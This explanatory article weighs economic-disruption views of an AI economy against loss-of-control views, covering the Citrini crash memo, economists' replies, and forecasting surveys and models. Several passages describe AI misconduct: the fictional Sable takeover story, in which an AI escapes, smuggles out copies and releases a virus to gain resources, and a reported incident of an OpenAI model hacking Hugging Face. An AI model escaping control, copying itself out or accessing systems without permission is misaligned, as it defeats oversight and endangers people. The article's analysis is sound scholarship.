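# Economic disruption or loss of control: the dispute over where an AI-driven economy leads

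## What the two sides disagree about

Many economists, AI developers and AI safety researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over a large share of the work people are now paid to do. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter about an economic transformation that they called "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek make nearly the same comparison in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. There is much less agreement about where such a transformation leads. On the transition view, the disruption may be very large, but people remain in charge and can manage it with growth, markets and redistribution. On the loss-of-control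 view, the same trajectory is likely to end human control over the future unless somebody changes it.

The dispute is puzzling because both views can start from the same premise. Two readers might agree that AI will soon do most of today's office work but fear different outcomes. One worries about unemployment and imagines something like the financial crash in Citrini Research's fictional memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The other worries about extinction and would side with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to the notes to the podcast *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, he thinks losing your job "should be the least of your worries".

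The two sides easily talk past each other. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of his warning about the continued existence of humanity, and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Altman had meant extinction, and people on Twitter mocked the senator. But in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles suspects that the two threats may be more closely related than they sound, because people whose work nobody needs might end up with very little control over the resources that keep them alive.

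### The terms

Transitional harm means unemployment, lower wages, inequality or financial crisis while an economy adjusts to AI. The word "transitional" implies that the adjustment will end somewhere tolerable. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes one future in which it does, as workers move from old kinds of expertise to new ones, and another in which machines strip human expertise of its economic value. The hard problem would then be keeping a democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. This second future would be a permanent change, though not yet a loss of control.

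Full automation means that machines can do every paid task at least as well as people and more cheaply. Machines could match people at every task long before they are cheaper. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes only that computers will be able to do any task with a finite amount of computing power. Firms might then still leave some tasks to people because they could earn more by using the computing power elsewhere.

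The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, and it can fall towards zero even if wages do not fall. In Restrepo's model, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power that could replace her. If H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and Q is the economy's stock of computing power, the labour share cannot exceed H / (Q + H). This ceiling is one half when Q equals H and one per cent when Q is 99 times H, and it approaches zero as Q grows without limit. Restrepo still expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed. Workers therefore need not be poor when the labour share is close to zero, but almost all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

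An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Even the deepest economic depression does not qualify if the world recovers from it.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct or correct the AI systems and institutions that decide their future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of it and plots 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity. The dispute is mostly about the most severe cases, where the loss is general and lasting, and writers describe two routes to them.

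One route is AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and overpower or outmanoeuvre people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell such a story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The computer scientist Boaz Barak summarises the story in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). An AI called Sable comes to want to escape, smuggles out copies of itself and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, and its projects eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

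The other route is gradual disempowerment, in which firms, governments and audiences replace people with AI step by step, without any plot by the AI. Each step is sensible enough by itself, but eventually human wishes have little influence over what happens. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues set out the idea most fully in a 2025 paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper and thinks the problem would remain even if the world survived the other threats.

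An AI system is usually called aligned if it does what its developers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly, for AI systems that taken together serve the good of humanity. In the discussion beneath his essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation run by AI systems to make scientific progress. The foundation keeps its intellectual property and reinvests everything. Its AI systems do exactly what the founder asked, yet no person receives any income from it and no one can redirect it, perhaps not even the founder if he later changes his mind. Alignment in the narrow sense would prevent a takeover, but it would not prevent an economy from filling up with foundations like this one.

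### Three outcomes that can come apart

Mass unemployment, loss of control and extinction can each occur without the other two. The Great Depression, for example, was a case of mass unemployment alone. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, it is the only time on record when US unemployment stayed above 10 per cent for an extended period. Americans could still vote out their government, as they did in 1932.

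Loss of control without economic disruption has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, takes this as a sign of things to come. The failure was limited and local, and it did not involve jobs. People might even live comfortably under a general and lasting loss of control. Barak counts a future ruled by AI, or by a small group of unelected people, as bad even if everyone is materially well off.

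Misuse of AI could cause human extinction without AI first causing unemployment or escaping human control. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) says that people who expect far better models than he assumes in his own list of worries fear that a single person could use one to produce a bioweapon. An AI that helped would be obeying its user, so nobody would have lost control of it, and this could happen without any earlier change in the labour market.

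Economic disruption and loss of control could occur separately, but that does not show that they are likely to. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, places job loss and extinction on one spectrum. He argues that mass unemployment would require models quite a bit better than those of early 2025, and that the worst scenarios would require even better ones. On his account, people who fear for jobs are considering less capable models than people who fear extinction.

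Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that people get what they want by earning and investing, and also by forming alliances, persuading others and acting politically. In her view, an AI that has different goals and is better than people at all of these will win resources away from them by the same means, whether or not it ever attacks anyone. Grace concedes that if people lost only their jobs, the result would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. However, she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy and persuasion.

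A defender of the transition view should dispute that last step. Pensioners and children have little or no market value as workers, yet they keep an income and legal protection because other people care about them and the law gives them rights, so skill is not the only source of power. Grace could answer that working adults uphold those laws, and that nobody would if all adults were in the pensioners' position. That answer has some force, but it depends on who controls the police, the courts and the machines by then, which her short essay does not discuss.

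### Two questions and four positions

Surveys of the debate tend to sort opinion into camps along a single spectrum. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, divides views on AI and jobs into three loose groups. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, divides views on AI in general into three groups. One sees AI as a "mirage" and worries about hype, fraud and misallocated capital. Another sees it as a "normal technology" and worries about uneven adoption and brittle systems. The third sees an "autonomous power" in the making and worries about concentrated power and loss of control.

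A single scale from weak AI to strong AI puts the fear of losing control at the strong end. An economist who expects AI to do nearly all work, but expects people to stay in charge, has no obvious place on it. It works better to ask separately whether the economic disruption will be large and whether people will stay in control.

| | People stay in control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Small or slow disruption | Narayanan and Kapoor; forecasters at Goldman Sachs | An early takeover, which Grace considers possible |
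| Large disruption | Trammell; many other economists of transformative AI | Mowshowitz; Kulveit; Grace; Yudkowsky and Soares |

Forecasts already differ widely between the rows. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, while Goldman Sachs expected a rise of about half a percentage point as workers adjust. Transformer traces the gap to two disagreements, one about how capable AI will become and one about diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gave the normal-technology view its name, belong in the top row mainly because they expect diffusion to be slow. They compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades, so "small" here must mean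 small in any one decade.

Economists of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy about as much as industrialisation did) fill the lower left cell, but many of them assume that position rather than argue for it. Kulveit's essay objects to this, citing Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which forecasts modest effects, and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which forecasts very large ones. In his view, both take for granted that institutions hold and that AI remains a thing people own. In the discussion he estimated that, on the present course, the chance of such assumptions holding is about one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell. These are personal estimates with no derivation. One commenter replied that Trammell needed only a short disclaimer that he assumes good alignment and the survival of law and markets. That seems right for Trammell's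 essay, but a reader who misses the disclaimer will think economics has shown that people are safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to place than the table suggests. Their central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with anything like present techniques and understanding, then everyone on Earth will die. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by segyges, quotes this claim in order to dispute it. Such an AI could obviously transform an economy, but nothing in the Sable story requires mass unemployment first, and a quick takeover would belong in the upper right cell of the table. Calm employment figures would therefore be some evidence against gradual disempowerment but hardly any against a sudden takeover.

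Other authors decline to answer the second question, or either of them. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume different paths of AI capability and calculate what each would do to US output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Their scenarios are modest, substantial and extreme, and in the modest one unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely, and it invites readers to enter their own assumptions about capabilities on its web page *What will our economic future look like?* Restrepo's model is also conditional. He derives what happens to wages if AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing, in a competitive economy that pays workers and owners what they contribute. His equations cannot determine whether people would still govern such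 an economy.

Conditional work is fine as long as the conditions are stated with the conclusion. Kulveit illustrates the danger of leaving them out by calculating that if an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The calculation is correct if the assumptions are independent, but they probably are not, since courts and property law are also more likely to have survived if alignment has been solved. The true figure should therefore be higher, which weakens his point but does not refute it.

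### What would decide between the views

Five questions separate the positions, and an author's answers to them mostly settle which cell he or she ends up in.

1. Will human work keep its value? Optimists appeal to comparative advantage, which belongs to whichever party gives up least of other output to produce a thing, even if the other party is better at everything. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* grants the principle and objects that people can stay employed and still become worse off.

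2. Will people keep their property? If the labour share goes to zero, everyone has to live on capital or on transfers. Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs, and that its value depends on the state's ability and will to enforce it.

3. Will people keep political influence once the economy does not need them? In the Middle Ages land was the scarce factor and the lords who controlled it held the power, as Anton Korinek recalls in the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, states and companies that no longer need ordinary people will have no incentive to care about them. Barak expects voters in economic pain to force a government to act, provided that the country is still a democracy, and he is not sure that it will be. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of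 AI*, thinks that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed political dangers of this sort.

4. What will AI systems aim at? Barak's impression is that current models fail in ways connected with the task they have received, and do not pretend to do it while covertly pursuing some unrelated goal. He does not rule out that this will change as models improve. For Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares is still open at three points.

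5. How much weight should a small probability of extinction carry? Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that the risk could be real and would still have more urgent harms come first, because researchers have limited resources. *The Problem*, a statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls on governments to halt development. The institute does not think the probability small, so part of that disagreement is about the odds. But two people could settle on the same odds, say one in a hundred, and still disagree about how much present harm it is worth accepting to bring them down.

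## The Citrini scenario and the replies to it

Citrini Research's fictional memo of 22 February 2026 is a good test case because both economists and people who fear extinction have replied to it. The firm wrote it with Alap Shah, who had asked whether investors' hopes for AI might come true and be bad for the economy. The memo takes the form of a note to investors dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak.

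### How the spiral works

The trouble in the memo starts with software. By late 2025 a competent developer using AI coding tools can copy the main functions of a typical business program in weeks. Corporate customers threaten to do this when they negotiate with suppliers, and one gets a 30 per cent discount. Customers that lay off staff also need fewer licences. ServiceNow sells workflow software by the seat, so a client that cuts 15 per cent of its workforce cancels 15 per cent of its licences. ServiceNow then lays off its own people and spends the savings on AI.

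Other firms with many office workers do the same, and the result is a loop with "no natural brake". Firms lay people off and buy more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers earn less, and they protect their profit margins with more AI and more layoffs. In an ordinary recession, the cause wears off. For example, after building too much, builders stop, interest rates fall, and construction starts again. In the memo, the cause is the continuing improvement and falling price of AI, which a recession does not stop.

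In the scenario, spending falls sharply because the people who lose their jobs earned a lot. Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all US consumer spending, and assumes that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and people like her push down existing drivers' pay.

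One would expect weak sales to slow down spending on AI too. Citrini's answer is that firms pay for AI out of the wage bill, as in this example of one firm's yearly costs:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $100 million | $70 million | −30% |
| AI | $5 million | $20 million | +300% |
| Total | $105 million | $90 million | −14% |

The firm's AI spending quadruples while its total costs fall by a seventh, which is how AI suppliers can boom during a consumer recession. But the example does not fit the memo's claim that "every dollar saved on headcount flowed into AI capability". Half of the $30 million the firm saves on wages goes to AI suppliers. The other half stays with the firm as profit, or goes to its customers if competition forces prices down.

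The crisis then spreads to finance. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, had grown to more than $2.5 trillion by 2026, and the funds had lent a good part of it to software companies, assuming that subscription income would continue. In the memo, the customer-service company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan in 2027. The funds should be able to survive the losses because they have no depositors who can demand their money back, but their managers also own life insurers and have put policyholders' savings into the same loans. When regulators demand more capital against the loans, the insurers have to raise money or sell into a falling market, and in November 2027 share prices crash.

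The last part of the scenario concerns mortgages. Lenders hold about $13 trillion of home loans, which they made assuming that borrowers would keep roughly the same income for decades. In the scenario, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 per cent in the year to June 2028. Arrears are still well below their 2008 level, so a mortgage crisis is only a fear at this point. If it came, Citrini would expect the S&P 500 to fall to about 3,500.

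This is probably the weakest step in the scenario. The borrowers in the memo put down 20 per cent, so someone who bought a house for $1 million owes at most $800,000. After an 11 per cent fall the house is still worth $890,000, and a borrower who cannot pay can usually sell it and clear the loan. Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears gradual disempowerment, makes the same objection in his long reply to the memo.

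### The market's reaction and the first dates

The post that launched the memo had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On the next trading day, Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 closed down 1.0 per cent and the Dow Jones index closed down 822 points, or 1.7 per cent, according to CNN figures carried by NBC Palm Springs (2026).

Nobody can say how much of this the memo caused. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) listed President Trump's new tariffs first and the fear of AI second. Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) reported that shares in the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9 per cent, and IBM fell 13 per cent. But Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) links IBM's fall to new features that Anthropic had just added to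 its coding tool. Shares in the private-credit managers KKR and Blackstone lost 7 to 8 per cent during the day. According to *Stock Market Update*, they had been falling since the week before, when the Financial Times reported that a rival, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals. Investors were clearly nervous, but that is not evidence that the spiral would work as Citrini describes.

The first dates in Citrini Research's memo fall in October 2026. In its scenario, the S&P 500 is close to 8,000 that month and the Nasdaq index is above 30,000, levels 17 and 33 per cent above their closes of 23 February. ServiceNow's growth in new contracts slows from 23 to 14 per cent in its third-quarter report, and US job openings drop below 5.5 million. The yield on ten-year government bonds then falls from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent over four months. In the first week of October it is too early to judge most of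 this, because ServiceNow usually reports its third quarter late in the month and the scenario gives the bond yield until early 2027 to fall.

Even if those two numbers turned out to be exactly right, they would be weak evidence for the memo, because anyone optimistic about AI might also have forecast a boom in 2026. Citrini's scenario diverges from its critics' expectations in 2027, with a recession by the second quarter and 487,000 new claims for unemployment benefit in a single week of the third.

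Early evidence is mixed. On 26 February the payments company Block said it was cutting about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 staff, and its head, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to "intelligence tools", according to the newsletter Braun & Brains. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply to Citrini by Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, reported that job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year in the same week. Flight also put yearly investment in AI at $650 billion, or about $160 billion a quarter. Citrini's memo put data-centre spending during the crisis at $150 to 200 billion a quarter, which is roughly the present level of AI investment.

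### Where the money goes

Citrini uses "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that no such thing exists, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to somebody. If a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 people in Manhattan, the owner of the chips gets paid. Flight makes the same point from the spending side, arguing that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

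That argument refutes Ghost GDP, but it does not rule out a slump. The accounting rule holds even in a depression, because when people buy less and firms therefore produce less, output and income fall together. Citrini's own timeline has real GDP shrinking for two quarters by the middle of 2027, which is consistent with the rule. The rule does show that one has to ask who receives the money workers used to earn and how much of it they spend.

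Suppose the example firm's employees used to spend 90 cents of every dollar they earned, so that losing $30 million in wages cuts their spending by $27 million. If the AI suppliers spend their whole $15 million on data centres and salaries, and the firm's owners spend half of their $15 million, total spending falls by only $4.5 million. If suppliers and owners both spend only half, it falls by $12 million. The percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on investment. Citadel Securities concedes that owners of capital spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. Flight thinks demand would fall permanently only if redistribution kept failing and investment opportunities ran out at the same time. Albrecht adds that the memo itself describes heavy spending on data centres, so there is evidently something to invest the savings in.

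His other main argument is that Citrini overlooked how price changes would slow the downturn. When ServiceNow loses revenue, its customers' costs fall. Cheaper services leave people with money for other things, and workers move to whatever they have a comparative advantage in. Rapidly falling prices might, however, lead people to hoard their money, a worry the economist Tyler Cowen addresses in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He answers that AI would bring new goods so attractive that people would buy them at once. People would also have reason not to wait because they would know that one more purchase will mean less to them once goods are plentiful.

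Cowen's answer works for people who have money. The former product manager has lost three quarters of her pay, so prices would have to fall by three quarters before her wages bought as much as they used to. Her mortgage payment is fixed in dollars and would not fall with prices. General deflation increases debts like hers relative to incomes, so the price argument is much less reassuring about the financial half of the memo than about its first half.

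Citadel Securities also makes an argument that does not depend on anyone's spending. Replacing office workers at Citrini's pace would take vastly more computing power than the world now uses. Firms would bid up its price until some human work was cheaper again, and the layoffs would then stop. New technology also tends to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once the most profitable users have it. Flight argues that AI can help to improve itself in the laboratory without spreading through offices at the same speed. This argument seems the best reason to doubt the memo's dates, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the mechanism, since companies are building data centres as fast as they can and a shortage of computing power would ease with time.

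History partly supports Citrini's scenario. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes an exchange between Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, himself a critic of the memo, and the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky. Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head grew but wages stagnated. The comparison supports a fear for workers rather than of a crash, because output kept growing, so demand must have kept up despite stagnant wages.

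### Which remedies need a government

Albrecht's claim that basic principles rule out the memo's story from the start is too strong, as a formal model by two economists shows. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find that AI may lead to a slump even though it raises what an economy could produce. In their model, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to capitalists, who spend less. Wages in dollars adjust slowly, so actual output can drop below what the economy could produce. The slump appears when the authorities do not react. The central bank can turn it into a boom by loosening policy, although AI also makes it harder in the short run to have both low inflation and high employment.

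The economists' replies therefore differ in how much they depend on government action. Scarce computing power, slow adoption and investment by the AI industry would limit the damage even if Washington did nothing. Restoring the rest of the lost demand would take a central bank or a legislature, and keeping people like the product manager solvent would take a legislature, because lower interest rates give no income to someone without a job. Flight partly admits this. His list of conditions for a lasting slump includes "no fiscal response", along with much faster adoption, almost total replacement of labour, negligible new investment and unlimited computing power. Noah Smith is similarly relaxed in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*. He doubts that AI will cause a crash, and he thinks the remedies are already known in case it does.

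The Citrini memo describes a government that acts too late, but it does not deny that a remedy exists. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on work, and in the scenario receipts are 12 per cent below forecast by 2028, just when more people need help. Labour's share of national income has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent in four years. One proposal in Congress would pay displaced workers directly, partly out of a tax on AI computing, and another would give the public a claim on the profits of AI. Politicians quarrel over both, and neither has become law.

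Axios questions the memo's assumption that Washington would not act aggressively as unemployment rose. Citrini recalls that the US government ran deficits of 15 per cent during the pandemic, and answers only that everyone then expected the emergency to pass. But by June 2028 in the scenario, the recession is over a year old, a presidential election is months away, and protesters have blockaded the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. Politicians would have strong reasons to send out money. A late and badly aimed response seems likelier than none. It would come after many people had lost their jobs and some their homes, but it would probably be enough to stop the loop.

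### If people keep control, and if they do not

Mowshowitz accepts more of the mechanism than most economists do. He thinks Citrini gives a clear causal account of how office layoffs could become a problem for the whole system, though he does not believe this would end in a crash. His main reply is to divide the future into two cases.

In the first case people stay in charge. Mowshowitz argues that production is then growing enormously, and a government that can tax it can send households money straight away and repair the tax code later. The central bank can create money to offset falling prices. Pandemic spending was costly because it chased a shrinking supply of goods, but here the supply is growing and the state can outgrow its debts. Cowen, by his account, thinks ordinary monetary policy would be enough. Mowshowitz wants government spending as well, but he sees no unsolvable economic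 problem in this case.

In the second case people lose control, and the public debt and the S&P 500 no longer matter to them. So he doesn't think the memo's financial crisis deserves to be the main worry in either case.

The first half of the argument depends on the power to tax, because rising output can fund the remedy only if the state can tax it. Wages are easy to tax because workers live in one place and employers report what they pay. A company that earns its profits from AI can book them in a country with lower rates, and the companies with the most to lose would have a lot of money for lobbying. Mowshowitz replies that a state without the power to tax has bigger problems than a recession. That is true, but it means the reassuring case already assumes a good deal of political control, and the deadlocked Congress in the memo is a reason to doubt that assumption.

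Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that one could invest in. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answers that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly bullish, for example to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off. Mowshowitz sees no contradiction between this advice and their worries, because shares in AI companies could keep rising until people lost control, and nobody could collect on a bet against humanity afterwards. By this reasoning, high share prices are poor evidence that people will stay in control, and those who worry can't easily use investments to show that they are right.

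Mowshowitz also objects to the memo's long list of losers. In the memo, software firms, card companies, delivery apps, office workers and drivers all do badly even though output per hour is soaring. But if total output is growing, somebody must be getting more. When DoorDash can no longer charge high fees, for example, drivers and diners keep the difference. All people could lose at once only if the gains went to the AI systems themselves.

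That holds as long as output is growing. In an ordinary depression, nearly everybody can lose without anyone capturing a surplus, because output falls, and the memo's 2027 recession could be of that kind. Citrini also names winners, the founders and early investors of the AI companies, who grow rich on a scale that "makes the Gilded Age look tame". As written, the scenario describes extreme inequality among people, and the AI systems own nothing in it.

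### Whether the memo already describes a takeover

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the memo implies a takeover. In the memo, AI agents are smarter and faster than people and make most decisions in business and daily life. He expects such systems to speed up AI research until they are far beyond human control, and he doubts that humanity would make it from the memo's 2027 to June 2028. He would not rank the economic troubles among the ten most important problems.

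Citrini Research rejects this reading in advance: "This isn't bear porn or AI doomer fan-fiction." In *Good Things Are Good* (2026), the columnist Josh Barro accepts the disclaimer and treats the memo as a story about a mundane financial crash, with no AI overlords. But the disclaimer only shows what the writers wanted to write about, not what would happen next in the world they describe.

The memo's description of AI capabilities largely supports Mowshowitz's argument. In its account of June 2028, AI agents write essentially all code and carry out research tasks that last many weeks, and the best are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". The agents of 2027, however, mostly shop, handle customer service and replace office staff, so the memo does not put superhuman systems in charge as early as he suggests.

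Mowshowitz can find almost nothing in the memo about the AIs' motives. The shopping agents follow their users' preferences. The only hint of other motives is a joke about agents that go looking for "bigger paperclips", which alludes to a thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. In the scenario, people still coordinate the work at the highest level, Congress still debates, and an election is coming. Citrini never mentions whether anybody has solved alignment. Mowshowitz himself adds the premise that systems this capable would end up in control by default. A reader who rejects that premise can accept the whole memo without expecting a takeover.

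The unemployment figure weakens the inference further. If AI were better than almost everyone at almost everything, and as cheap as the memo describes, far more than one worker in ten should be out of a job by 2028. Mowshowitz himself calls 10.2 per cent highly conservative. Perhaps the layoffs have only just begun by June 2028 and full automation will follow, in which case he is right to worry about who is in charge. Or perhaps the systems are weaker than that one sentence suggests. AI that is good at office work but still needs people to direct and check it might produce unemployment of roughly 10 per cent, and it would give much less reason to fear a takeover.

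## How large a disruption economists forecast, and what their models assume

Citrini Research invented its figures for a story and did not estimate how likely they were. Economists' estimates differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18 per cent a year. A survey and a model, both from 2026, help to explain the gap because they separate what AI will be able to do from how much that will change the economy.

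### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey, which took about eight hours to complete, between October 2025 and February 2026.

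Respondents first divided their probability among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so the rapid one could come true even if most firms had changed very little.

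Economists gave 39 per cent to slow progress, 47 per cent to moderate and 14 per cent to rapid. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious, with 45 per cent on slow and 13 per cent on rapid. Both groups were forecasting which scenario a panel of experts would later pick as the best match, so the 14 per cent is best read as the chance that the rapid description fits better than the other two. The chance that AI will be able to do everything in that description must be lower. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's standing panel of experts, objected that answers to a similar question were not plain probabilities, and the institute changed its wording.

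The respondents then forecast the economy twice, once based on their own view of AI and once assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, about 62 per cent in the United States today.

| Median forecast for about 2050 | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, own view of AI | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
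| GDP growth a year, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation rate, own view of AI | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation rate, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the economists' rapid scenario. They compare that scenario with the slow one, in which labour force participation still falls to 59.2 per cent, mostly because the population is ageing. Participation is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario, which equals about 11 million of today's 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, and they round this down to 10 million.

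That disruption would be large but not unprecedented. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, notes that the decade from 1992 to 2001 was the last in which the United States grew by more than 3.5 per cent a year. The richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of all wealth, a share they last held in 1939. Forecast unemployment is 6 per cent, far below the figure in Citrini's memo.

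There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 per cent a year, and for participation from 45.5 to 61 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of the experts contacted finished the survey. The researchers gave more weight to economists from under-represented regions and experience levels, but people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts may still differ from those who declined.

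### How the Anthropic model turns AI into unemployment

Unlike the survey, the September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. Anthropic's institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells AI. That is a reason to examine the inputs closely, and the paper lists all of them.

The model treats the economy as a great many tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task as many instances, such as the review of one particular contract. Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity. The first is the share of tasks that AI affects (m), the second is the share of their instances that people actually do with AI (d), and the third is the saving on each instance, measured in logarithms (a). Because workers earn 60 per cent of national income at the start, the gain is roughly

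productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

In the middle scenario, called "substantial", AI affects 30 per cent of tasks. People use it in 40 per cent of the instances of those tasks, and it cuts the cost of each of those instances by a little over a third (0.45 in logarithms). The direct gain is about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 per cent, mainly because AI makes capital more profitable and the economy accumulates 14 per cent more of it.

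Who receives the gain depends on whether AI replaces workers or assists them. When a machine takes over an instance of a task, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Workers recover part of the loss if new tasks appear for them. Korinek and colleagues also assume that tasks depend on one another, so workers benefit as the tasks that still need people become relatively more valuable when the rest get cheaper.

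Unemployment arises in the model because people cannot change occupation overnight. About 62 per cent of workers are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), and the rest, such as builders and electricians, are in jobs that AI does not affect. Displaced cognitive workers have to look for work in the second group. In normal times, their search there is only 17 per cent as effective as in their own field. Korinek and colleagues cut this to 4 per cent in the extreme scenario because so many people would be looking at once. Cognitive wages also fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off.

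| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all task instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
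| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other occupations 34 per cent higher. Labour's share of income is 45 per cent instead of about 60, but the economy is a third larger, so workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. All the extra income goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive group's income, though Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

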